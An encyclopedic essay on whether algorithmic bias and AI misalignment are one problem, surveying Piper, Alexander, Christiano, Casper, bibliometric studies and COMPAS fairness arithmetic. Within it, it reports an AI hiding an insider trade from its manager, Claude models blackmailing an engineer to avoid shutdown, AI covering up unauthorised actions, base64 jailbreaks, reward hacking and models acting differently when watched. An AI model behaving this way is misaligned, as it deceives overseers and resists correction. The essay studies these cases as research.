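# How AI safety and rationalist writers relate algorithmic bias to misalignment

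## Kelsey Piper's account of two camps, and how it stands now

Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference in how an AI system treats groups of people, such as races or sexes, that people consider unfair. Kelsey Piper's Vox article *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers* (2022) gives the example of a system that refuses a woman the credit limit it would grant an identically qualified man. A system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its designers intended, and alignment is the technical problem of building AI systems that try to do what their designers want. Some writers use "alignment" more broadly for any AI that serves human values, while the researcher Paul Christiano limits it to what a system is trying to do. The mathematician Olle Häggström's *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) cites an early case of the kind of behaviour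 that worries alignment researchers. In an experiment, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 managed a simulated stock portfolio, acted on an inside tip although management disapproved of insider trading, and then left the tip out of its report to its manager.

Two research communities have grown up around such failures. The AI ethics community works mainly on present harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy and lack of accountability. The AI safety community works mainly on loss of control, catastrophic misuse and other extreme risks from capable AI, up to existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Safety writers do much of their arguing on LessWrong, the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum and Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. These sites serve the overlapping groups of rationalists, who study how to reason better, and effective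 altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. Writers there disagree about how bias relates to misalignment. Some call bias an early, small case of misalignment, some call it a separate problem, and others use it as a test case for alignment tools.

### The quarrel as Piper described it

Piper's article, published on 10 August 2022, described the two groups of researchers as well as the problems they worked on. She wrote that ethics teams at universities and the major AI labs worked on data privacy and on the bias that systems absorb from their training data. Alignment teams also worked at universities, but at fewer labs. They feared that as systems grew more powerful, the usual ways of training and overseeing them would stop working, and that humanity would end up handing its future to systems whose goals nobody understood or could change. Piper thought alignment was in some ways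 the bias problem on a far larger scale, and she asked why the two groups got on so badly. Ethics researchers accused alignment researchers of ignoring harm that AI was already doing, while alignment researchers dismissed ethics work as "glorified public relations" for technology companies.

Piper contrasted the two camps with climate science, where people who study today's heat waves and people who model the worst cases rarely accuse each other of wasting time. She thought the AI camps clashed because public understanding of AI and attention to it were scarce, so each camp saw the other's publicity as a loss to itself. She added that no one could count on the companies to care. She quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who said that leaders at the large labs disagreed about how much safety mattered and that some barely cared about it.

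A few months later, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then on leave at OpenAI, described the split more rudely in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. By Häggström's account, Aaronson said that until recently he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less the same thing, but had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". He compared them to the People's Front of Judea and the Judean People's Front, the feuding and barely distinguishable rebel groups in a Monty Python film. Häggström thinks the quip is exaggerated but truer than one might wish.

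The joke assumes that the two sides want roughly the same thing. Contributors to the EA Forum have made a similar point seriously. They say that the divide is mostly social clustering, that no philosophical difference is sharp enough to explain it, and that the animosity comes from the different politics each group attracts. One of them did name a substantive difference: fairness researchers care a great deal about linear models, which are simple weighted formulas of the kind a lender might use, but it would be strange for a safety researcher to care about them at all, because they are far too small to become dangerous in the way safety researchers have in mind.

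Piper described both camps as trading insults. Häggström, who says that his own heart is on the safety side, expected to find the same symmetry, but found that calls for the other side to withdraw from the debate came overwhelmingly from ethicists. The safety researchers he spoke to were annoyed at being told to stop talking. His short list of exceptions includes a remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that machines which replace humans as the apex intelligence are a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. Hinton added in the same sentence that bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently". Häggström complains that Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, two critics of AI safety, quoted Hinton without that addition. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), a study of how AI research treats anti-Black racism, also omits it. The asymmetry does not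 necessarily reflect well on the safety side. Another EA Forum contributor described safety writers' usual attitude to fairness research as somewhere between "useless" and faintly positive, and people who hold that view have little reason to campaign against the research.

### How separate the two fields are

Since late 2025, three teams have tried to measure the gap by sorting thousands of papers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. They classified papers with only safety keywords as safety and papers with only ethics keywords as ethics; 9.5% had both. Among authors with at least two papers,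 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category. Of the possible pairs of a safety author and an ethics author, 16.9% were connected within five steps of co-authorship, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were assigned at random.

The gap is smaller than it looks from the first of those figures. Just over half of the authors in that network (2,328 of 4,564) counted as mixed, because their papers contained keywords from both lists. Roytburg and Miller also call the links between the fields fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between them. But when they shuffled the labels, the share was still 52.9%, so most of that concentration comes from the structure of the whole network rather than the divide between safety and ethics.

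Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, sorted papers into ethics and safety by where they came from. The 1,775 ethics papers are everything from the field's two main conferences since 2018. The 1,780 safety papers, including preprints, come from an existing collection and from 35 labs and individual researchers. They labelled the papers by topic and found much common ground. Both fields work on opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance, and they were most struck by the overlap in methods for learning human values and preferences. Work on algorithmic bias and facial recognition was largely on the ethics side, and work on catastrophic risk and self-improving agents on the safety side.

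The two fields share topics but rarely engage with each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engages with the other field and on how far it combines the two. They class 95.4% of the papers as "disengagement". Of the other 163, 72 set the two fields' concerns side by side without quite joining them, 59 bridge them, and 32 attack the other field's framing. Ethics papers make up 26 of those 32, which fits Häggström's impression that the complaints come from the ethics side. With only 32 such papers, open hostility, the first thing Piper and Aaronson noticed, hardly appears in the research literature.

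The scores don't justify the word "disengagement." Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a paper gets this label if it never mentions the other field, even when it is about something like noise in image classifiers and its writer hasn't refused anything. The results for the smaller categories are also uncertain. When the two researchers checked a sample by hand, their agreement with the model was only moderate on one scale and weaker on the other (Cohen's kappa of 0.48 and 0.38, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores. They also warn that their collection may miss discussions on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, a related site for technical work. Safety writers argue about bias on both sites.

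Silva and Oduro started with 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. A second pass removed papers that raised ethics or safety only as a side note, leaving 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers. About 78% of the ethics abstracts mention harm that AI does to people or social groups, compared with 11% of the safety abstracts. Eight safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities.

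Silva and Oduro told the model to file social bias in language models under ethics unless a paper studied it mainly as a safety problem of the most advanced models. They concede that the finding "race research is classified as ethics" is therefore "partly true by construction", and they offer three measures they consider independent of the labels. One of these, how often safety papers mention race, is not independent, because the rules had already moved most such papers elsewhere. The other two are better evidence. Of the 254 papers that focus on race, 55% appeared at three ethics conferences that publish 2.5% of the collection, and only 3 used safety vocabulary to describe the racial harm.

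They also compared their labels with those of Roytburg and Miller on 4,317 papers that both teams had sorted. Silva and Oduro agreed with 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics labels but only 27% of their safety labels. They moved most of the other safety papers to reliability or general machine learning, because they had reserved "safety" for work on highly capable systems. All three counts are consistent with Piper's picture of two groups that mostly work apart, but the size of the gap depends heavily on which definition of safety is used.

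### Whether one worry crowds out the other

Piper's explanation of the quarrel rests on the belief that any attention one camp gains is lost by the other. Häggström explains why this need not be so. He considers two neighbouring fields, A and B, inside a larger field C. If C receives a fixed amount of attention and money, every gain for A is a loss for B. But publicity for A may persuade people that C as a whole matters. C then grows, and B can gain enough from that growth to end up better off than before.

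Events since 2022 fit poorly with the simplest version of Piper's explanation. If scarce attention were the only cause of the quarrel, it should have cooled when public attention to AI became plentiful after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Instead, Häggström records a surge in complaints from the ethics side after two open letters about extreme risks from AI in the spring of 2023. Perhaps researchers watch their share of the attention more closely than the total. If so, the ethics side could have noticed safety research catching up. In Silva and Oduro's counts, safety research rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when it overtook ethics at 6.0%. Ethics held between 5% and 7% of a fast-growing total and grew from 318 papers a year to 1,213, although its share at the general machine-learning and language conferences had fallen to 4.2% by 2025.

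*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the most direct test of the distraction claim. The two political scientists ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them American and some British. Participants read five news headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits; a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated outcomes of each kind. Depending on the experiment, they judged how capable AI was of causing an outcome, how likely it was and how much it would matter.

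Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not reliably lower concern about present harms, which participants in the third experiment considered likelier than existential ones whatever they had read. One result in the second experiment did suggest distraction. The existential headlines lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (adjusted p = 0.051). The third and largest experiment, which Hoes and Gilardi designed partly to replicate the earlier two, showed no such drop. Friedrich's *More evidence x risk amplifies action against current AI* reports a much smaller survey, of 82 people, that suggested the opposite effect. Respondents who first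 answered questions about AI safety reported more support for policies against AI bias.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, took the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, because the experiments measure what members of the public think after reading a handful of headlines. They do not measure rivalry among researchers, which was Piper's subject, or how foundations, editors or legislators divide their money and time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI systems as human-like, similarly concludes that the result counts against distraction in individuals but does not settle whether distraction affects funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

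The evidence on those institutional questions is thinner, but it mostly points the same way. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk, Lauwaert and colleagues (2025) examined the premises of the distraction argument and judged it largely unsupported, since attention to immediate concerns had not fallen and in some cases had grown alongside talk of existential risk. Häggström cites a 2023 tally in which AI ethics gained attention and resources in the months after the open letters, but he cautions that too much else was happening to infer a cause. Such gains cannot settle the matter, because the complaint from ethics researchers is that their field would have received more without the safety boom, and counts of papers or headlines cannot show what it would have received. The two fields are most likely to be in real competition over money. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh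 allow that funding, lobbying and geopolitics may be the main drivers of open confrontation between the fields, but they left all three out of their study.

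## The view that bias and misalignment are one failure at two scales

Piper thought the fields of AI bias and alignment were working on much the same problem. Her 2022 article called alignment the problem of AI bias "writ (terrifyingly) large". She argued that society is handing decisions to systems that it does not fully understand and cannot always audit, and that lawmakers know too little to regulate them. In 2022 these systems were still, in her word, "stupid", with a narrow scope and limited computing power. When they did harm, it was mostly because they repeated harms already present in their training data, as when a lender's system offers women less credit, or because somebody misused them on purpose. The damage was limited because they had no good model of the world and no real power. But some teams were working to give AI a better model of the world, and others were trying to build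 AI-powered drones, bombs and factories. A far more capable system running a weapons factory could do far more harm than the lender's system if people understood it no better.

Brian Christian had a similar idea when he began his book *The Alignment Problem* in 2016. He said in episode 92 of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin and Harris, 2021) that he had suspected technical safety research and research on fairness, accountability and transparency were parts of one project, because both try to make machine-learning systems do what people want. He thought the same problem affected a parole formula with six parameters and a language model with 100 billion, so he would have disagreed with the EA Forum contributor who found linear models too small for a safety researcher to care about. About half the people he tried the idea on rejected it, but Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, told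 him that the two problems were closely related even at a technical level. On another podcast, Tech Refactored, Christian mentioned newsfeeds, self-driving cars and the risk scores used in detention and parole decisions, and said that the alignment problem was "very much already here".

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, offers a general reason why bias and misalignment might have a common cause. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports his view that no "reward function", the precise statement of what a machine should maximise, can include every goal, exception and caveat with the right weight. The machine then pursues what its designers wrote down at the expense of what they left out. A bank that trains a model only to predict who will repay has left out fairness in this way, though Russell was not discussing bias in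 particular. He also fears that capable robots would try to stop people from switching them off, and the bank's model does nothing comparable.

### ChatGPT as evidence in 2022

In December 2022, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Scott Alexander wrote an essay that shifted the argument from the harm a chatbot's racist answers might do to whether its makers could control it. OpenAI had tried hard to stop journalists from tricking ChatGPT into saying "I love racism". Its main method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. Users got racist answers anyway. Alexander said his argument did not depend on whether one thought the effort vitally important or "incredibly cringe". OpenAI wanted it to succeed, put very able people on it and failed, and those people admitted that they had no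 better technique ready for the much more powerful systems of the next decade.

Piper had traced most of the harm to training data. Alexander accepted that ChatGPT might have learned some of its racism from people, but it also failed in ways no human would. It explained how to hotwire a car if the request was written in base 64, which encodes data as a string of letters, digits and symbols. Cleaner training data would not obviously have prevented that.

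He also doubted that more correction would eliminate the failures. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained a story-writing AI to leave out violence, and by Alexander's account it had to find and penalise about 6,000 bad responses to halve the failure rate. Another 6,000 might halve it again without ever bringing it to zero. At that pace, cutting failures to a thousandth of their original rate would take ten halvings, or 60,000 corrections. A large company could manage that, and Alexander expected OpenAI to solve its public-relations problem, but he thought the method would be inadequate once a single failure could be disastrous.

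Training against offensive answers could also make a chatbot less truthful, even when it succeeded. Alexander guessed that OpenAI had asked its raters to reward answers that were helpful, true and inoffensive, and these aims can conflict. When asked whether men are taller than women on average, ChatGPT gave an inoffensive but false answer. If trainers then penalised such falsehoods, they might bring back the offensive answers. This counts against the view that work on bias is automatically work on alignment, since OpenAI also wanted its chatbot to be truthful.

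Alexander's last worry was that systems cleverer than ChatGPT could behave well while their trainers were watching and do as they liked afterwards, which OpenAI's form of RLHF could not prevent. He ended by pleading that people who want less racist AI and people who fear that AI will kill them "need to get on the same side right away", because neither group will get what it wants from companies that cannot control their products.

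The essay makes a good case that OpenAI lacked control of its model in 2022, but it bears less directly on algorithmic bias. A chatbot that says something racist after a user tricks it has failed to behave as its makers intended, but it has not necessarily treated two groups of people differently. A model that users cannot trick in this way might still rank job applicants by race.

The philosopher Leonard Dung made a more careful version of the argument in 2023. He considers a system misaligned when its goals differ from its designers' goals, and he says a system has a goal if ascribing it helps people predict, understand or control the system's behaviour. A weak chess program that loses still has the goal of winning, so Dung attributes its losses to lack of ability. He thought two other cases did show misalignment. In the first, an agent that OpenAI trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners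 scored more points by circling and crashing into things than it could have by racing. In the second, ChatGPT confidently stated falsehoods and, when users asked it to pretend, made racist, antisemitic and homophobic statements. His cases therefore include biased output, but only in the form of offensive text.

To call this misalignment, Dung had to show that ChatGPT could have done better. He argued first that avoiding racist text is no harder than writing fluently, which ChatGPT already did. Second, he argued that small changes to a prompt often produce better answers, so the model must already have had the ability. Third, he argued that a more capable model may do worse, because it detects subtle racist stereotypes that a weaker one misses. The first reason is persuasive. His evidence for the second comes from reasoning, mathematics and general writing, and the third, for language models,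 is a possibility he did not measure. Dung concluded that some misalignment is the default result of machine learning and that it becomes more dangerous and harder to detect as systems improve, though he allowed that a more capable model might generalise better from human feedback.

Dung's test also leaves out much of what people call bias. One contributor to *Book review*, an Alignment Forum page on Christian's book, discusses an image classifier that labelled Black people as gorillas. The contributor points out that no set of labelled photographs could have taught the system why that mistake was so much worse than others, because it would have needed to know about the history of racism. By Dung's standard, this looks like the same kind of failure as the weak chess program's. The lender's system may also fall outside the test. If its designers care only about repayment and are content with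 the results, the system does what they want, so it is biased but not misaligned. Dung treats whose values a system should serve as a separate problem, which he calls "ethical alignment". The argument from a common cause works best for bias that designers tried to remove and could not.

### Bounded and unbounded harm

An EA Forum reply to Piper called her "writ large" passage "exactly wrong". The writer objected that bias is a bounded problem, because existential catastrophe is effectively outside its scope, while a misaligned system might take almost any action, most of them unrelated to discrimination. The writer also expected catastrophe by default, since training could leave a system with a more or less random goal even if its designers had chosen a good one. On that view, an advanced AI that merely reproduced US systemic racism would be among the best 0.01% of outcomes.

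The writer gave no calculation for the 0.01% and admitted to being unsure of the reasoning. The objection is still a good one against anyone who thinks the stakes are equal, but Piper did not, as the word "terrifyingly" shows. We also can't infer much about a harm's cause from its size, since a loose wire can silence a doorbell or bring down an aircraft. And bounded problems are not always easy to solve. The writer links to a proof that fairness to groups and fairness to individuals can conflict irreconcilably, which is in tension with the post's suggestion that alignment, unlike ethics, lacks clear solutions.

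A better reason to doubt the "two scales" picture is that a sufficiently advanced system might resist correction, which would make the problem different in kind as well as in size. Engineers can test the lender's model for bias, change it and test it again, because the model has no way of deciding to hide its bias from an auditor. Dung thinks that a very capable AI could understand how people train it and that they can shut it down, and that it would then have reason to behave well until it was strong enough to act against them. Tests of such a system would mislead engineers, who might have no chance to correct the first serious error.

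The EA Forum writer nevertheless agreed with Piper that the camps should cooperate, partly because Google had dismissed Timnit Gebru, who had co-led its ethical AI team. The writer reasoned that if a concern as familiar as racism could not restrain a large company, alignment researchers could expect even less success with their stranger concern.

### What alignment training changes

These arguments concern older chatbots. Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, writing on LessWrong as evhub (2025) in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. Holding both views is reasonable, but it exposes a weakness in treating small failures as warnings of large ones. If ChatGPT's behaviour in 2022 was evidence that later systems would be dangerous, better behaviour since then should count as some evidence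 that they will not be. Alexander can answer this objection because he expected the embarrassing failures to become rare and feared systems that pretend. There are now signs of that too. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude and other AI systems have aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems and have tried to cover up unauthorised actions.

Some of the best evidence for a common cause comes from research on blackmail. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models, in fictional tests, sometimes blackmailed an engineer who was about to shut them down. They mainly blame gaps in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat, while the tests had the model acting on its own with software tools. They think that in unfamiliar situations Claude fell back on what it had learned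 in its first stage of training, from text that includes science fiction about badly behaved AIs. Two of their results fit this explanation. Claude misbehaved more in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, and training on invented stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the misbehaviour, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. If they are right, Claude learned to blackmail much as earlier models learned racist stereotypes, which is close to what Piper supposed.

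Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) links bias and misalignment more loosely. It cites the antisemitic comments of xAI's chatbot Grok alongside the blackmail threats of Microsoft's Bing, and attributes both to a poor understanding of where a model's character traits come from. But the two failures could both be poorly understood and still have different causes.

Bias and misalignment may need different remedies even where they have the same cause. In CITRIS's *Brian Christian on the Challenges of Integrating Human Values into AI Systems*, Christian recommends several safety tools for use against bias. One estimates which concepts a network relies on. Google researchers used it to show that some image models depended heavily on the colour red to recognise fire trucks, which could make them unsafe in Australia, where many fire trucks are white and neon yellow. Another would let a model flag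 questions it cannot answer reliably, as a last safeguard against faulty training data. Both should help with a system that has learned the wrong pattern, but the second would do little about a deceptive system with an accurate model of its situation.

Experiments by Kutasov and colleagues show how narrow a correction can be. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in situations very like the tests, but misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included reasoning about ethics and values, it fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much text, to about 1%. Yet training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Very different examples, in which the AI advised users facing ethical dilemmas, matched the best test result with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model trained on them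 also did better on an audit. Alexander had expected penalties for racist remarks to discourage sexist ones as well, but thought such carry-over "only goes so far". The effect of the advice examples carried over further than that, from conversations with a user to a model acting alone.

Other findings cast doubt on this as a general cure. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that identical alignment training can leave two models with different values, depending on which principles their earlier training documents discussed. Lindsey, writing seven months after Kutasov's team at the same company, thinks that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards, as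 Dung's boat did. If the same methods do not prevent both blackmail and reward exploitation, there is little reason to assume they would prevent bias.

In August 2026 Anthropic tried treating failures separately. *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes how Claude, training other models, found fixes for ten kinds of alignment failure. One was violating privacy, which Piper had listed among the concerns of ethics teams. Because Claude worked on one failure at a time, the results don't show whether a single fix could have dealt with several. The percentages from Kutasov's team also leave this unclear, because they average tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing people for crimes. Bias and misalignment would share a remedy only if the same advice examples also made a model offer equally qualified men and women the same credit limit.

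## The view that alignment is a separate problem

In December 2022, the same month Alexander urged the two camps to get on the same side, Paul Christiano asked people to stop confusing alignment with the ways companies use it. Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center, used the word narrowly, for systems that are "trying to do what their designer wants them to do". He did not think it was his job as an alignment researcher to decide what designers ought to want. If alignment succeeds, one developer can let its system produce sexual content or comment on politics, while another can forbid both. Customers can choose between them, and legislators can set limits.

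Christiano cared about the technical problem mainly because he thought that, without a solution, AI was reasonably likely to cause an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction. He put the total risk at 10–20%. In December 2022, he worried that if companies used alignment methods to train extremely cautious chatbots, people who found those chatbots irritating might conclude that alignment meant "making AI systems inoffensive" and turn against the whole field. Developers had already encouraged this confusion by describing their products as more or less "aligned", as OpenAI did in January 2022 when it released InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

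Alexander had made a similar distinction when he said that his argument did not depend on whether stopping ChatGPT's racist answers was a worthy aim. Christiano agreed with Alexander that existing systems were misaligned, and thought they were useful for testing alignment methods. He objected only to judging the methods by what a particular company did with them.

### Obedient systems that discriminate

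On Christiano's definition, an aligned system can discriminate. This can happen through indifference alone, as with the lender whose designers care only about repayment. Malice makes it worse, because an aligned screening system will carry out a landlord's wish to exclude Black tenants more reliably than a system that follows instructions badly. A misaligned system can also be fair, in the sense that it treats every group alike. The GPT-4 trader deceived its manager by hiding its insider tip, but nobody accused it of favouring one race or sex.

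*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) makes the same point from a safety engineering perspective. It criticises AI developers for treating a system as safe once it does what they intended, because systems that meet well-intentioned specifications still cause harm. Ethics researchers have a further complaint. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers often trace a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers ask whose values and interests the objective represents.

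However, the definition does not put all bias outside alignment. Christiano called existing systems misaligned in the sense that they "will often do things their designers didn't want", and ChatGPT fit that description when it produced racist text, which OpenAI did not want. This sense is looser than his definition, because a system can do something its designers didn't want while still trying to do what they did want. For example, a hiring model might be trying to rank applicants fairly and fail because its data are poor. Christiano's distinction works well for bias that designers chose or ignored, but much less well for bias that they tried to prevent.

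One reader of Christiano's post asked why anyone should work on making AI obey its designers rather than serve humanity's values as a whole, since obedient AI might concentrate power in a few hands. Christiano doubted that anyone could build AI that could serve humanity's overall values but not those of a smaller group. He thought people who disliked what AI did for their political opponents should oppose that particular use, or AI development itself, rather than hope that nobody could control it. He also thought it better for customers, developers and regulators to choose a system's properties than to leave them to accidents of training. This is a good answer on discrimination, since a law against biased lending does little if lenders cannot change how their systems behave, although the same research would also help a landlord who wanted to discriminate.

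The narrow definition of alignment also has drawbacks. One EA Forum contributor argued for a broader one, partly so that AI labs would remember that their obligations go beyond making AI do what people want, but conceded that the argument was lost. The meaning of "safety" has narrowed less openly. According to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the concept that safety researchers believe they are using differs from the one they apply to particular cases, including research on algorithmic bias. For example, a researcher can sincerely define safety as preventing harm from AI and still not count a study of biased lending as safety research.

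### Why wanting fairness is not enough

Even designers who want a fair system have to decide what fairness requires. Suppose groups A and B have 100 people each, and 50 people in A and 20 in B will commit another crime. A tool flags 50 people in A as high risk, 40 of them correctly, and 20 people in B, 16 of them correctly. In both groups, it flags 80% of the people who will reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags will reoffend.

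So far the tool treats the groups alike. But its 10 mistakes in A fall on 50 harmless people, while its 4 mistakes in B fall on 80. It therefore wrongly flags 20% of the harmless people in A and only 5% of those in B. The arithmetic forces this gap, because the share of harmless people wrongly flagged is always the product of three numbers:

(reoffenders ÷ harmless people) × (wrong flags ÷ correct flags) × (share of reoffenders caught)

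For A this gives 50/50 × 10/40 × 0.8 = 0.20, and for B it gives 20/80 × 4/16 × 0.8 = 0.05. The second and third factors are the same for both groups, so the whole difference comes from how many people in each group reoffend.

A designer can close the gap only by giving up something else. If the tool flagged another 12 harmless people in B, it would wrongly flag 20% of harmless people in both groups, but only half of the people it flagged in B would reoffend. A judge would then have to treat the same flag as stronger evidence against someone from A than against someone from B. If the designer instead cut the rate of wrongful flags in A to 5% and kept the flags 80% reliable, the tool could catch only 20% of A's reoffenders and would miss the other 40.

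The example is a simplified version of a real dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. According to *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022), COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants high risk twice as often as white defendants, and wrongly rated white defendants low risk twice as often as Black defendants. Yet its high-risk ratings were about equally reliable for both groups. The news organisation ProPublica had cited the gaps in error rates as evidence of racial bias. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016), Alexandra Chouldechova showed that these gaps followed directly from using an equally reliable tool on groups that reoffend at different rates.

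The 2017 version of *Fair prediction with disparate impact* states the general result that when groups reoffend at different rates, a tool whose flags are equally reliable for each group must make unequal errors, either in flagging harmless people or in missing reoffenders, unless it never flags a harmless person. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan independently proved a related impossibility result. Chouldechova also showed that unequal error rates can disadvantage one group when people rated high risk receive stricter penalties, even if the tool itself has no predictive bias, and she did not conclude that COMPAS was harmless.

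This supports Christiano's distinction. A perfectly aligned tool would equalise whichever quantity its designer chose, but better control over the tool would not help the designer make that choice.

### How rationalist reviewers read the conflict

Reviewers of Brian Christian's book drew a different lesson from problems of this kind. *[Book Review] “The Alignment Problem” by Brian Christian*, posted on LessWrong, describes parole as a conflict between accuracy and fairness. The reviewer says that an algorithm that predicts crime as accurately as possible will release Black people less often than white people with identical criminal records, while one that treats the races equally will predict less accurately. That trade-off is real, but Chouldechova's theorem poses a harder problem. It shows a conflict between two standards that could each be called fair, so even someone who cared only about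 fairness would have to choose between them.

The reviewer's other example, marijuana arrests, is better. Black and white Americans report similar marijuana use, but police arrest Black people for it much more often. An algorithm that ignored race when setting punishments would punish Black users several times more harshly for each use. If it corrected for this, an arrested white person would receive a much heavier punishment than an arrested Black person in the same position. The reviewer thinks the answer here is to stop the unequal arrests, and treats parole as a harder case because one group does commit more crimes. But parole tools are usually trained on records of arrests or convictions too. If the figures of 50 and 20 in the worked example were counts of new arrests, some of the difference between A and B might reflect unequal policing. The arithmetic would still hold, but equally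 reliable flags would seem less fair.

The reviewer still welcomes biased algorithms as "a giant step forward" from biased judges, because people can at least debug an algorithm. That is plausible for a formula with a handful of parameters, but less so for a large neural network, whose workings may be as hard to understand as a judge's reasoning.

In his 2021 review of Christian's book, also titled *The Alignment Problem*, Peter McCluskey says he was initially sceptical of its focus on existing AI, because most writers who share that focus miss how large a catastrophe could be. He came to respect the book, partly because it leads readers to wonder whether today's mistakes are the "tip of an iceberg". He concludes that people who try to turn fairness into exact criteria find that their own intuitions conflict. Christian explains how to strip gender associations from the words a system has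 learned. When researchers did this, the system judged "grandmothered in" as appropriate as "grandfathered in", which struck McCluskey as choosing a viewpoint rather than reaching a neutral one. It also isn't obvious which words should be changed, since whether "rabbi" implies a man depends on whether the congregation is Orthodox or Reform.

Both reviewers thus treat disagreement about values as part of what makes alignment hard. The LessWrong reviewer says that the ultimate solution is a machine that embodies human preferences, but that these contradict one another even within a single person. Christiano has a more modest aim. He has said that working out the subtleties of human values is not a significant part of his research, and that nearly everything he cares about involves "very simple aspects of our preferences". People who disagree about which error rate to equalise can agree that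 AI should not kill them. Alignment researchers can therefore leave the fairness problem unsolved if they aim only to prevent that, but not if they want a machine to act on human values in general.

### Casper's reply

Stephen Casper, an MIT researcher who works on interpretability, soon replied to Christiano in *Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications*. He called the post "a reply but not an objection" and accepted that a backlash was possible. But he wanted safety researchers to put much more emphasis on present problems, including self-driving cars, AI weapons and bias in systems that work with people or their data.

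Casper gave three reasons for working on AI harms short of extinction. First, these harms matter in themselves, as poor health and poverty do. Second, the work would produce technical tools and forms of regulation that people could adapt for more dangerous systems. For example, rules against discriminatory AI would require legal definitions of harm and ways for victims to get redress, and the resulting bureaucracy might slow the release of risky systems. Third, safety researchers needed allies, and he thought their failure to engage with present problems caused much more hostility than inoffensive chatbots did. He called this "overwhelmingly clear", though his evidence was mostly conversations with people who felt that the safety community had dismissed them.

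Christiano agreed with most of this and said that some near-term uses of alignment might deserve to be top priorities for altruists, but he disagreed about how far the lessons would carry over. He wrote that regulations suited to catastrophic risk are "extremely different" from those suited to harms from discrimination. Although some reuse might be possible, he would rather work directly on the rules he thought necessary. Casper's own example helps to show why, since redress can help a woman whom a lender has wrongly refused but would be no use after an extinction. Casper's case is stronger for requirements that apply before release, such as an outside audit, because an auditor could test for both kinds of harm.

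They also disagreed about research tools. Christiano was developing ways to detect when a model produces its answers by an abnormal process. He worried that a model might report what a human would say even when it had information that something else was true, or that it might detect when it was being tested and behave differently when it detected no test. He did not want people to judge this work as an attempt to make self-driving cars reliable, because they would then rightly ask why he didn't just find out which failures caused the most crashes and fix those.

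Casper answered that any misaligned model has a bug, meaning some set of inputs that makes it do bad things. He struggled to think of a tool that would find hidden misalignment but no other bugs. Another reader suggested a detector that checks whether a model is giving users the information it has. This would do little for a self-driving car, because its unsafe driving doesn't come from concealing an ability to drive safely. Casper replied that the detector worked by comparing a model's internal activity across contrasting inputs, and that the same technique could look for other things. By the end they nearly agreed that general improvements to the technique would help find other bugs, while improvements specific to truthfulness might not.

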